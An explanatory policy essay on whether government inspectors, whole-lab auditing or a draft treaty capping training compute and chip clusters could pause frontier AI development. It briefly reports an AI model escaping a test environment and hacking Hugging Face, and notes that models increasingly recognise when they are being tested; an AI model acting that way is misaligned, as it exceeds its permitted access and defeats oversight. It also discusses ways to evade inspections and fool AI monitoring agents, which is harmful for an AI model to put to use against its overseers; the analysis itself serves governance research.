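# Could government inspections pause frontier AI development, and which agencies should run them?

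## What a pause would have to stop, and what an inspector can do

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A pause stops a specified part of their work for a set time or until a stated condition holds. A slowdown, which many people now call pacing, only limits the speed of the work. Some researchers think governments could impose either one now by sending inspectors into the companies and agreeing with rival states, especially China, that they will do the same. Others reply that nobody has worked out these plans in enough detail to rely on them.

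In 2023, Elon Musk and more than 30,000 others signed a Future of Life Institute letter urging labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (R&D World, 2026). Another early plan, *Coordinated Pausing*, tied a pause to test results and cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2026, lab leaders took up the idea of a pause.

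In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They were worried about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. They wrote that Anthropic expected to use the option if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for an industrywide pause, which slightly overstates it. Both Fortune and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. That may be a reason to doubt the company's motives, but it doesn't change the practical requirements that Favaro and Clark listed: several well-resourced labs in several countries must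 stop under the same conditions, each must be able to check on the others, and somebody must settle in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at launch, all from employees of frontier labs. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The letter's one request, reprinted by the newsletter thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that Washington support international work on the technical and political tools needed to control how fast AI research advances once AI systems do much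 of it. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to stop or slow down, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but a first-day tally set against LinkedIn headcounts found that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained why labs would ask a government to slow them all down. Each lab might be safer if all of them slowed down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do. A lab can stop by itself, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that summer that his company had partly done so. Favaro and Clark, however, think such a halt mostly changes which lab leads. Inspection is supposed to change these incentives, because a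 company or state that can see its rivals have stopped has less to lose by stopping too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is much too soft, objected to its talk of stronger oversight: "Oversight might sound nice, but how does it solve the problem?" The same question applies to any inspection scheme, because inspectors are only as useful as the rule they enforce. The letter doesn't specify that rule. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

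### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model usually starts with one very large training run, called pre-training. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts that data well. Researchers measure the size of a run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. A pause at this stage would forbid any run above a set number of operations. Much of the research on verification, or how one party checks that another keeps a rule, focuses on this kind of ban. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of a run as a stand-in for danger, but concede that a future agreement may have to cover the later stages of development instead.

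The next stage is post-training, and its most important form is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A pause on post-training would stop companies from improving models they already own. If only large first runs were banned, a lab could keep post-training last year's base model as long as the extra computation stayed under the limit. A better model doesn't always need more training compute. The research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, although it treats this as an exception to a long upward trend.

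Then there is the research around the runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research computing went into the models they released:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
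| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

This count already includes post-training in the "final run". The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data (training material written by AI models) and unreleased models. The figures measure dollars rather than operations, have wide error bars, and predate much of OpenAI's growth. Epoch AI puts the company's compute commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion. A ban on large runs would also stop some of this other work, since unreleased models can be large. But labs could continue smaller experiments and keep looking for better algorithms, which produce the same ability with fewer operations. Epoch AI observes that labs short of compute already rely on such savings, and cites the methods of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A cap on run size might push all labs to do the same, and a limit fixed in FLOP would then allow more capable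 models each year.

AI agents now do a growing part of AI research. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, using compute that cost about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. An inspector enforcing a rule about large runs would still miss an experiment this small. The agents also mostly did inference, the running of a finished model, which is what every paying customer does.

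To halt that kind of work, a government has to restrict what companies use their models for. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the fullest set of options. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training, which would slow the work without stopping it. The simplest option is a real pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and leave any surplus idle. Even then, a lab could stockpile training data before the start date, its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run, and it could pay an outside firm to generate data with the lab's model and send back the results. The group would therefore also forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

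### Testing, auditing and inspecting

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's records, systems and conduct against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers the safety and security practices of whole companies. In an inspection, an official examines premises, equipment, records or staff under legal or treaty authority. Unlike an auditor, who often comes at the company's invitation, an inspector has a right of entry. Some plans combine auditing and inspection, such as the 2026 proposal for whole-lab inspection, which would put auditors throughout AI companies.

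Governments have so far mostly asked for evaluations, and an example shows why these cannot police a pause. An American order of June 2026 invites developers to hand over a new model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. One tracker that R&D World cites puts the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days. If a lab follows both figures, and the release to partners counts as the release, the government's testers first open model A 79 days before the lab releases model B. Denain and Wu, to match spending with models, assume that companies spend a model's research compute about a quarter of a year before its release. Work on B is therefore probably well under way while the testers examine A, and even a perfect examination of A would tell them almost nothing about B.

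A state that tests another state's AI model must also make sure that the model is the one the other state really uses. Scher and Thiergart count this among the main problems of evaluation between states.

### Four conditions for an enforceable pause

Inspectors can hold a developer to a pause if four things are true:

1. They can see the activity that the rule forbids.
2. They can tell it from activity that the rule permits.
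3. Somebody has stop authority, the legal power to order work to cease or to withhold a permission without which it cannot go on.
4. The same work does not simply continue at an undeclared site, meaning a facility the inspectors do not know about, or in a rival country.

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that the largest data centres are about as conspicuous as uranium enrichment and can draw up to a gigawatt of power. Favaro and Clark call training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. I doubt they disagree, because Koser is describing the buildings, while Favaro and Clark are describing the computation inside them. Low-tech methods would be enough to monitor the buildings and their contents. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by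 visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

Counting chips does not help with the second condition, which looks to be the hardest of the four. Fist and colleagues describe meters that would infer the type of work from a data centre's electricity use, since pre-training tends to draw more power, in large coordinated peaks, while inference draws less and more evenly. They say it is an open question whether this would still work if a company disguised one as the other. Reinforcement learning should make the two harder to tell apart because, as Denain and Wu point out, much of it consists of running the model. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could keep fast links within the group but have only a slow connection to the outside, with enough bandwidth for text answers but too little for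 a large training run. They also propose that a data centre log its work, a trusted party re-run a sample, and the operator show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Most of the methods they survey need years of development, though they argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

A pause that stops capabilities work but allows safety work would be hard to enforce even if no one tried to cheat, because officials would have to classify experiments that usually involve both. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be so difficult for a regulator that it would rather require companies to publish the results of whatever they do with their safety allotment, which would remove most of the advantage of cheating. A broad ban is generally easier to check than a selective one, since an inspector needs very little expertise to confirm that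 a hall of chips is switched off, but it also stops more useful work.

Documents from 2026 differ on who should have the authority to stop AI development. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint for federal rules that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The labs can agree to stop, but they have no legal power over one another. An auditor working under contract has no legal power over them either, and can only report a breach and rely on others to act. The AI Futures Project notes that an agency able to compel audits may require an act of Congress.

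The fourth condition fails most easily through ordinary computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so inspectors who watch only the best-known labs would miss most of the chips. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, makes these chips more useful to anyone evading a pause. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of about 5,000 chips that could jointly carry out a large run, so they would track chips from the factory onward rather than search for secret buildings.

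### A domestic pause and a mutual one

The claim that governments could act now is much stronger for a domestic pause, which binds one government's own companies, than for a mutual pause, in which rival states each stop their own developers and want proof that the other has done the same. The AI Futures Project believes Washington could today require American companies to pace development, with essentially no further preparation. Fist and colleagues, who are warier of slowing development, agree that domestic enforcement may be feasible without new technology, because the threat of legal action does much to deter violations. A company's staff can testify against it, and the AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how a company uses its compute if the penalties were harsh enough.

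A domestic pause cannot stop AI development in China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and guesses that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted, because they would have no new American models to learn from or steal. That one-year estimate comes from a group that favours pacing. If it is roughly right, a domestic pause can last up to a year before it becomes very hard to sustain.

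The same group estimates that a mutual pause could last for years, perhaps decades. Inspectors would then face a state that can hide facilities and tamper with equipment, and each side would have to admit the other's people, or auditors both trust, to places it considers secret. Favaro and Clark point out that the arms control regimes they refer to took decades to build. Fist and colleagues expect that, without better verification technology, a reliable agreement would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that two unprepared countries might have to switch off the large majority of their AI chips for a time. If the agreement broke down, both sides could immediately use those chips for training again. Progress after a long mutual pause could then be faster than it was before.

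## The proposal to place auditors throughout AI companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose a joint American and Chinese slowdown based on whole-lab inspection, in which governments send people into labs to see what happens there. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the plan on 5 August 2026, about a week after the lab employees' open letter. They were replying to people who think a deal with China must wait years for tamper-proof monitoring technology, whereas they think only political will is missing.

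### What the inspectors would see and enforce

Inspectors from the United States and China would enter the frontier labs of both countries. They would have broad physical access, and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry (the running record of what the chips are doing). They could see about as much as a company's chief information security officer but could not operate anything.

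Choussat and Khoja write that much of this material already exists, since most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and of the jobs researchers submit to the chips. A lab would only have to give inspectors permission to read these records. To get through so much material, the inspectors might direct AI agents, either the company's own or outside ones they trust, to search it and flag possible violations. Inspectors would also work alongside lab and data-centre staff, question them about their projects and examine the hardware by hand.

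The proposal's top priority is a limit on autonomous AI research, meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would identify the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are for capabilities research. They could also limit how long agents work without supervision, monitor how much compute a lab uses for its own inference, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release by itself.

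For post-training, inspectors would measure how much a model had improved. If it had improved too much, they would have grounds to forbid its release or the training tasks that produced the gain. They could also check which skills the training data targets. Under the plan, a government might hold back skills such as coding, computer use and medical diagnosis. The plan would allow safety training, along with narrow scientific work in fields such as medicine and formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof that they work).

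Finally, inspectors could confirm that a particular data centre is fit only for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one way to convert it is to slow the connections between groups of chips. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, cables between racks of servers carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and a government could have them replaced with connections of about 100 megabytes a second, which are 4,000 times slower. Devices on the cables could hold traffic to an even lower rate. This looks like the easiest of the limits to check, since an inspector can see whether a cable is there. Experiments that fit inside one rack would continue.

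Inspectors couldn't enforce any of these rules themselves because they would have read-only access. If they discovered a forbidden run, someone with the authority to stop it would have to act on their report. Choussat and Khoja write that governments would enforce the limits, but they don't say which official would receive a report or how quickly that official must respond. An American inspector in Shenzhen would have to report to the Chinese government, which might have ordered the run.

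### How well the premises hold up

The plan depends on four claims: that labs already record their work, that people inside a lab would notice a large training run, that inspection would reveal little that spies cannot already steal, and that the United States and China each fear the other's recklessness enough to let inspectors in.

There is decent evidence for the claim about records, at least at the biggest American labs. Anthropic used unpublished internal data to describe how much of its research AI now does. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on AI, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI almost certainly had to meter each researcher's use to make that chart, but a company can meter its spending without keeping a complete record of its research. The claim about screens and keystrokes goes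 much further, and the plan makes it about "most AI companies" without naming one. I have seen no comparable evidence for Chinese labs.

Records also don't help until somebody reads and understands them. Fortune reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI had at least as much access to its own systems as any inspector would have, but an inspector whose only job is to look for violations might have noticed sooner.

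The claim that insiders would notice a hidden large run seems sound, although nobody has measured it. A frontier run occupies many chips that other teams want, and many people work on it. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller seeing it. The comparison doesn't extend to small experiments, because a lab starts far more of them than an airport has planes.

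They argue that states can steal trade secrets anyway. Lab employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company's Slack. A foreign government can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before it reaches the lab. Fist and colleagues support part of this argument in a report that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a day after the plan. They think well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal a model's weights, and that AI companies cannot prevent it.

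But a country that could steal AI secrets does not necessarily have them already. The Institute for Progress team estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months. It attributes much of this lead to chips, since the United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute, but thinks that better protection of American models would preserve or lengthen it. An inspector with standing access would get the whole record and could ask the staff to explain it, whereas a thief gets only fragments and risks exposure. The country that is ahead gives up more in an exchange of inspectors, so this premise is much weaker than the plan requires.

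Inspection could also make theft easier. The Institute for Progress team warns that some verification mechanisms give attackers and disloyal insiders new ways into a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the tension between transparency and security among the basic challenges of verifying AI agreements.

Inspectors can answer some questions without seeing a company's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted test questions and the model's weights then entered a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Google's hardware, and both stayed confidential. The trial is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a rival's finished model, but an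 inspector couldn't use this kind of test to learn what the lab's researchers are building next.

There is little evidence that the United States and China fear each other's recklessness. Choussat and Khoja argue that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue agents would hurt both countries, whichever one built the AI. Chinese leaders do talk about such dangers. Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July included language on human control and loss of control, according to MINT Research (2026). But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If Chan (2026) is right, Beijing would give up less by accepting limits on frontier research, but it may also see less reason to let Americans read its companies' messages. The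 plan offers only a prediction that the political will "could rapidly appear" as AI destabilises society. That prediction may be correct, but it is not a basis for inspecting labs today.

Fear would also have to last. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He was criticising Plan A, which would have both countries audit the supply of chips (*Introducing Plan A*). His objection applies at least as well to whole-lab inspection, where each side would have to trust the inspectors, the rules for classifying research and the people who settle disputes, and believe that the other side isn't using its inspectors as spies.

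Most of these difficulties would disappear if the US government sent only American inspectors into American labs, because it wouldn't have to share secrets with China or guess what the Chinese government fears.

### Classified projects and coercion

A state could agree to open its companies to auditors and then move its most advanced research to a military site. In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter objected that inspectors would not be able to see a classified site, and that the national security apparatus would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The commenter also doubted that governments could control compute without inspections, because research is hard to separate from inference.

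A defender of the plan replied that governments could track chips closely enough to keep large numbers of them out of secret sites. If a state refused to open a visible site to inspectors, its rivals could coerce it. The refusal alone would justify sabotage, the defender argued, even if the rivals didn't know what the chips were doing. The defender compared this to nuclear enrichment, where a state that shuts out inspectors faces pressure that can end in the destruction of its facilities.

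Choussat and Khoja describe the same fallback. If either country refused access or later withdrew it, the other could slow that country's AI development by imposing export controls or sabotaging key suppliers. It could also attack training runs directly, by poisoning the data or by damaging the chips with malware like Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges.

This fallback seems to conflict with the rest of the plan. If the Pentagon kept a cluster of AI chips closed to Chinese inspectors, the same rule would give China a justification for sabotaging it. Sabotage in response to a refused inspection could also start the spiral of retaliation that the article lists among the dangers that make a slowdown worthwhile.

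Other researchers suggest less violent measures, but none solves the problem. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says in its notes that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. It suggests whistleblowers as an extra source, since people on a secret project may themselves be frightened of what they are building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reviews 28 ways to check a ban on research, including resident auditors, and concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge. Secret projects now need human experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might talk. Detection gets harder as AI takes over the research, because a project will need only chips once AI systems can do nearly all the work.

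### What the plan leaves out

Critics have good reason to call this plan insufficiently rigorous. Choussat and Khoja describe whole-lab inspection as "straightforward and effective" and write that detecting forbidden work "may be largely trivial with human inspectors". Yet they don't estimate how many inspectors the plan would need, report any trial or measured detection rate, or clearly separate permitted research from forbidden research. For classified projects, they propose chip tracking and coercion. Their commentary doesn't justify that much confidence, though it is too short to settle all of these questions.

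A shortage of qualified staff could be enough to make the plan fail. Inspectors would have to understand AI research well enough to recognise a disguised experiment, and few people have that skill. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The Institute for Progress team counts barely 50 people in the world who work on technical AI verification. The team wants Congress to fund a staff of at least 184 at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. Those staff would also have a lot of work other than inspecting labs.

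Interviews also take up staff time, and an engineer in Shenzhen who tells an American inspector about a secret project runs a serious risk. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety, and protecting whistleblowers with measures such as asylum. Sending every employee on a confidential visit to the inspectors could hide who is talking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this option but calls it especially impractical for larger companies in the AI supply chain. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Inspectors could see only the most relevant people, but they would miss some others who know something.

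It's also unclear what the inspectors would forbid. The plan lists medicine and coding both among the skills a government might hold back and, in a narrower form, among those it might allow. It would permit safety training that doesn't produce a large increase in capabilities, but it doesn't define "large". Test scores wouldn't settle whether a company had broken the rules because, as Scher points out, researchers cannot reliably predict how much a given change should improve a model, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He thinks a surprising score can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation. He leaves open which research an agreement would ban, which avoids the problem of defining it. The Institute for Progress team suspects that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer may be impossible to verify, even in principle.

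The plan hardly discusses the risk that inspectors who can read every message and keystroke will use that access for other purposes. Scher warns that this kind of monitoring could serve political repression or suppress legitimate research. A government that took the plan seriously would need rules on what inspectors may keep and whom they may tell.

None of this shows that whole-lab inspection would fail. A government could test this fairly cheaply, and without China's consent, by placing inspectors in one willing lab, having a separate team secretly run forbidden experiments there, and counting how many the inspectors found.

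### Thresholds and technology first

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. They are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They want policies that target only serious and irreversible harms, and that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be safe. They oppose any policy that puts cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage, slows the spread of existing AI, or creates a regulator that is likely to be misused.

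The Institute for Progress team also uses "pacing" to mean something much narrower than a halt. The government would first set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. When a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and compute into safety work or into getting existing AI to more users. The team's example of a threshold is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Fist and Khan think that, with the right preparation, capabilities might still improve faster than they do today. Outside observers could therefore easily see no sign of a slowdown under this policy.

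The team also wants much better verification technology before anyone relies on a targeted agreement with China. CAISI and industry would run a consortium to build test equipment and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify. The team fears that without tools to check selective limits, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* likewise argues that technology would let the two countries pace development without naive trust. Koonin (2026), writing for the Hoover Institution, is more pessimistic and thinks the verification problem makes AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

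One of the consortium's projects would supply some of the evidence that whole-lab inspection lacks. Teams would receive small clusters of chips and sign mock agreements, such as a promise to run only inference. They would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. The Institute for Progress team admits that no competition would match what the best intelligence services might do. Contestants probably wouldn't blackmail an employee, for example, so expert reviewers would have to think through such attacks on paper.

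The two camps' proposals overlap. The Institute for Progress team wants CAISI to post its own staff inside frontier labs, where they would follow major research projects, internal use of new models and risk management. This would cover much of the American half of whole-lab inspection, although the staff would have no limits to enforce. The camps disagree mainly about order. Choussat and Khoja would start inspecting and use the years of delay to develop better tools. The Institute for Progress team would develop the tools first, although it accepts that a crisis might come before they are ready and that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

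Fist and Khan want to extend the American lead over China, but a reader noticed that this seems to require more of the research they might later slow down. Their main measures for extending the lead are export controls and protection against theft, which hold China back without speeding up American research. This weakens the objection, but China may be less willing to admit inspectors from a country that is tightening its export controls.

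### What a search of the logs could find

Nobody has published a detection rate for whole-lab inspection, but an example with invented numbers shows what the rate would depend on. Suppose a lab logs 100,000 jobs a month, 50 of which are forbidden, and inspectors review 1,000 jobs at random and recognise any forbidden job they see. Each job they pick has a 99.95% chance of being permitted, so the chance that all 1,000 are permitted is about 61% (0.9995 to the power of 1,000). The inspectors therefore have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one forbidden job.

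Auditors would have to review nearly 6,000 jobs to raise that chance to 95% in a single month. Alternatively, they could review 1,000 jobs a month for a year, which would give them a better than 99% chance of exposing the lab if it kept breaking the rule at the same rate. Those monthly reviews would occupy about six people for one lab if each review took an hour, and about 50 if each took a working day.

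Choussat and Khoja would start with the jobs that use the most compute. Inspectors who reviewed the 1,000 largest jobs would find any giant run in the log, whereas a random sample of the same size would have only a 1% chance of including it. But if the 50 forbidden jobs were all small, reviewing only the largest jobs would miss all of them.

AI agents could change this, because they can read the whole log. Suppose they flag 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 1% of the permitted ones. The inspectors would receive 45 real violations and about 1,000 false alarms, and could check them all with little more work than the random sample took. These accuracy figures are also invented, though, and a lab that wanted to cheat would try to fool the agents. The Institute for Progress team expects a constant cat-and-mouse game over AI inspectors. The plan also allows inspectors to use the company's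 own agents, but they would then be relying on a search tool trained by the company they are inspecting.

All these methods fail if the work is never logged, and much useful research needs very little hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation needed to develop each of 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that labs use by the thousand. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on large runs in the labs they can enter, but a researcher with a few chips elsewhere could keep looking for better algorithms.

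Developers still have to test those algorithms at scale, where many ideas that work in small experiments fail. To catch cheats, Scher would have inspectors review the code of large training runs for undeclared methods. A lab could still discover something in secret, but it would risk exposure as soon as it used the discovery in an inspected run. This wouldn't work against a state that also had a large secret data centre.

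## A draft treaty to halt large training runs

Inspectors who visit only known labs cannot rule out a secret data centre elsewhere. A treaty could address this by making every state account for nearly all of its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025, sets out such a treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

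The drafters present the text as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing. But they believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It is therefore a good test of the claim that governments lack only the political will to halt large training runs.

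### Limits on runs and on chips

The treaty would stop companies from making more capable general-purpose AI but let them keep running the models they have. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training on models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but a government can forbid large modifications to those models.

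These limits are well below the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for its open model gpt-oss-120B, so neither company could legally repeat its run. The drafters set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The technical body that administers the treaty could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even if their training runs exceed the ban threshold.

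Article V would require any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. The rule would therefore cover three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

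Each state would have 120 days to gather these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

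### What a threshold means in practice

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but a training run never uses all of that capacity. At 40% utilisation, one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time a cluster needs to reach a threshold is then:

time in seconds = threshold ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

By this calculation, 1,000 chips would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen chips would need about 156 million seconds, or almost five years.

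The drafters get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which roughly double a chip's speed. The table compares both estimates with the date by which the drafters want each size of cluster monitored.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Drafters' estimate (8-bit, 50%) | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
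| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 79 years | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of up to 1,000 chips, the deadlines are close to the drafters' estimates of how long a banned run would take. The largest sites could finish a banned run within hours, so governments would have to know where those sites are before the treaty takes effect. The drafters expect this, and their schedule has states track clusters of more than 1,000 chips, train staff and install cameras before day 1. A government that signed tomorrow could not meet that schedule.

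Under Article V, states must declare all their clusters within 120 days, but the drafters expect the search for those with between 16 and 100 chips to take two years. For much of that time, inspectors would rely on owners to report themselves.

The threshold and the permitted cluster size have to be set together because neither works without the other. If the treaty allowed 1,000 undeclared chips, their owner could complete a banned run in a month. If it kept the 16-chip rule but lowered the threshold tenfold, the time needed for a banned run would fall from five years to six months. The post-training limit has this problem because it is ten times lower than the main threshold. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 undeclared chips would reach it in about ten weeks.

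Lowering the limit on cluster size would solve the problem with the arithmetic, but the limit would be harder to enforce. The drafters think officials could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly impractical, though they would let the technical body reduce it to eight.

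Better algorithms weaken both limits. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train for it without seeking approval. Keeping the same protection would require shrinking the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one during the third. Officials would then have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

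Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The drafters therefore conclude that a limit on computation cannot last unless governments also restrict research.

### Who would inspect, and what they could stop

An Executive Council would govern the treaty and act by consensus, with only the United States and China as members at first. Under it, the Coalition Technical Body would set standards, coordinate inspections and collect the results. The council would appoint a director-general to lead the body for four years. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

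The draft doesn't specify the number of inspectors. National governments would do much of the work, searching their own territory and sending staff to watch each other's. The United States and China would also each run an independent verification effort based on their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

Inspectors would have the most power over medium-sized runs. Before starting one, a developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to agree to the run in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore prevent an American company from starting a run in Texas. Under whole-lab inspection, by contrast, auditors could read everything but would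 have no power to block a run.

Stopping a run in progress would be harder. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities, but the two council members, the United States and China, could each veto the body's decisions, including orders against their own labs.

Article VII requires continuous verification at declared sites. Inspectors could stay there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require operators to declare what their chips are doing. The technical body could also have some of the declared work re-run and limit the speed of connections between chips. The drafters cite two precedents for this constant presence, nuclear safeguards and the rule that American meat plants may not slaughter animals without inspectors present.

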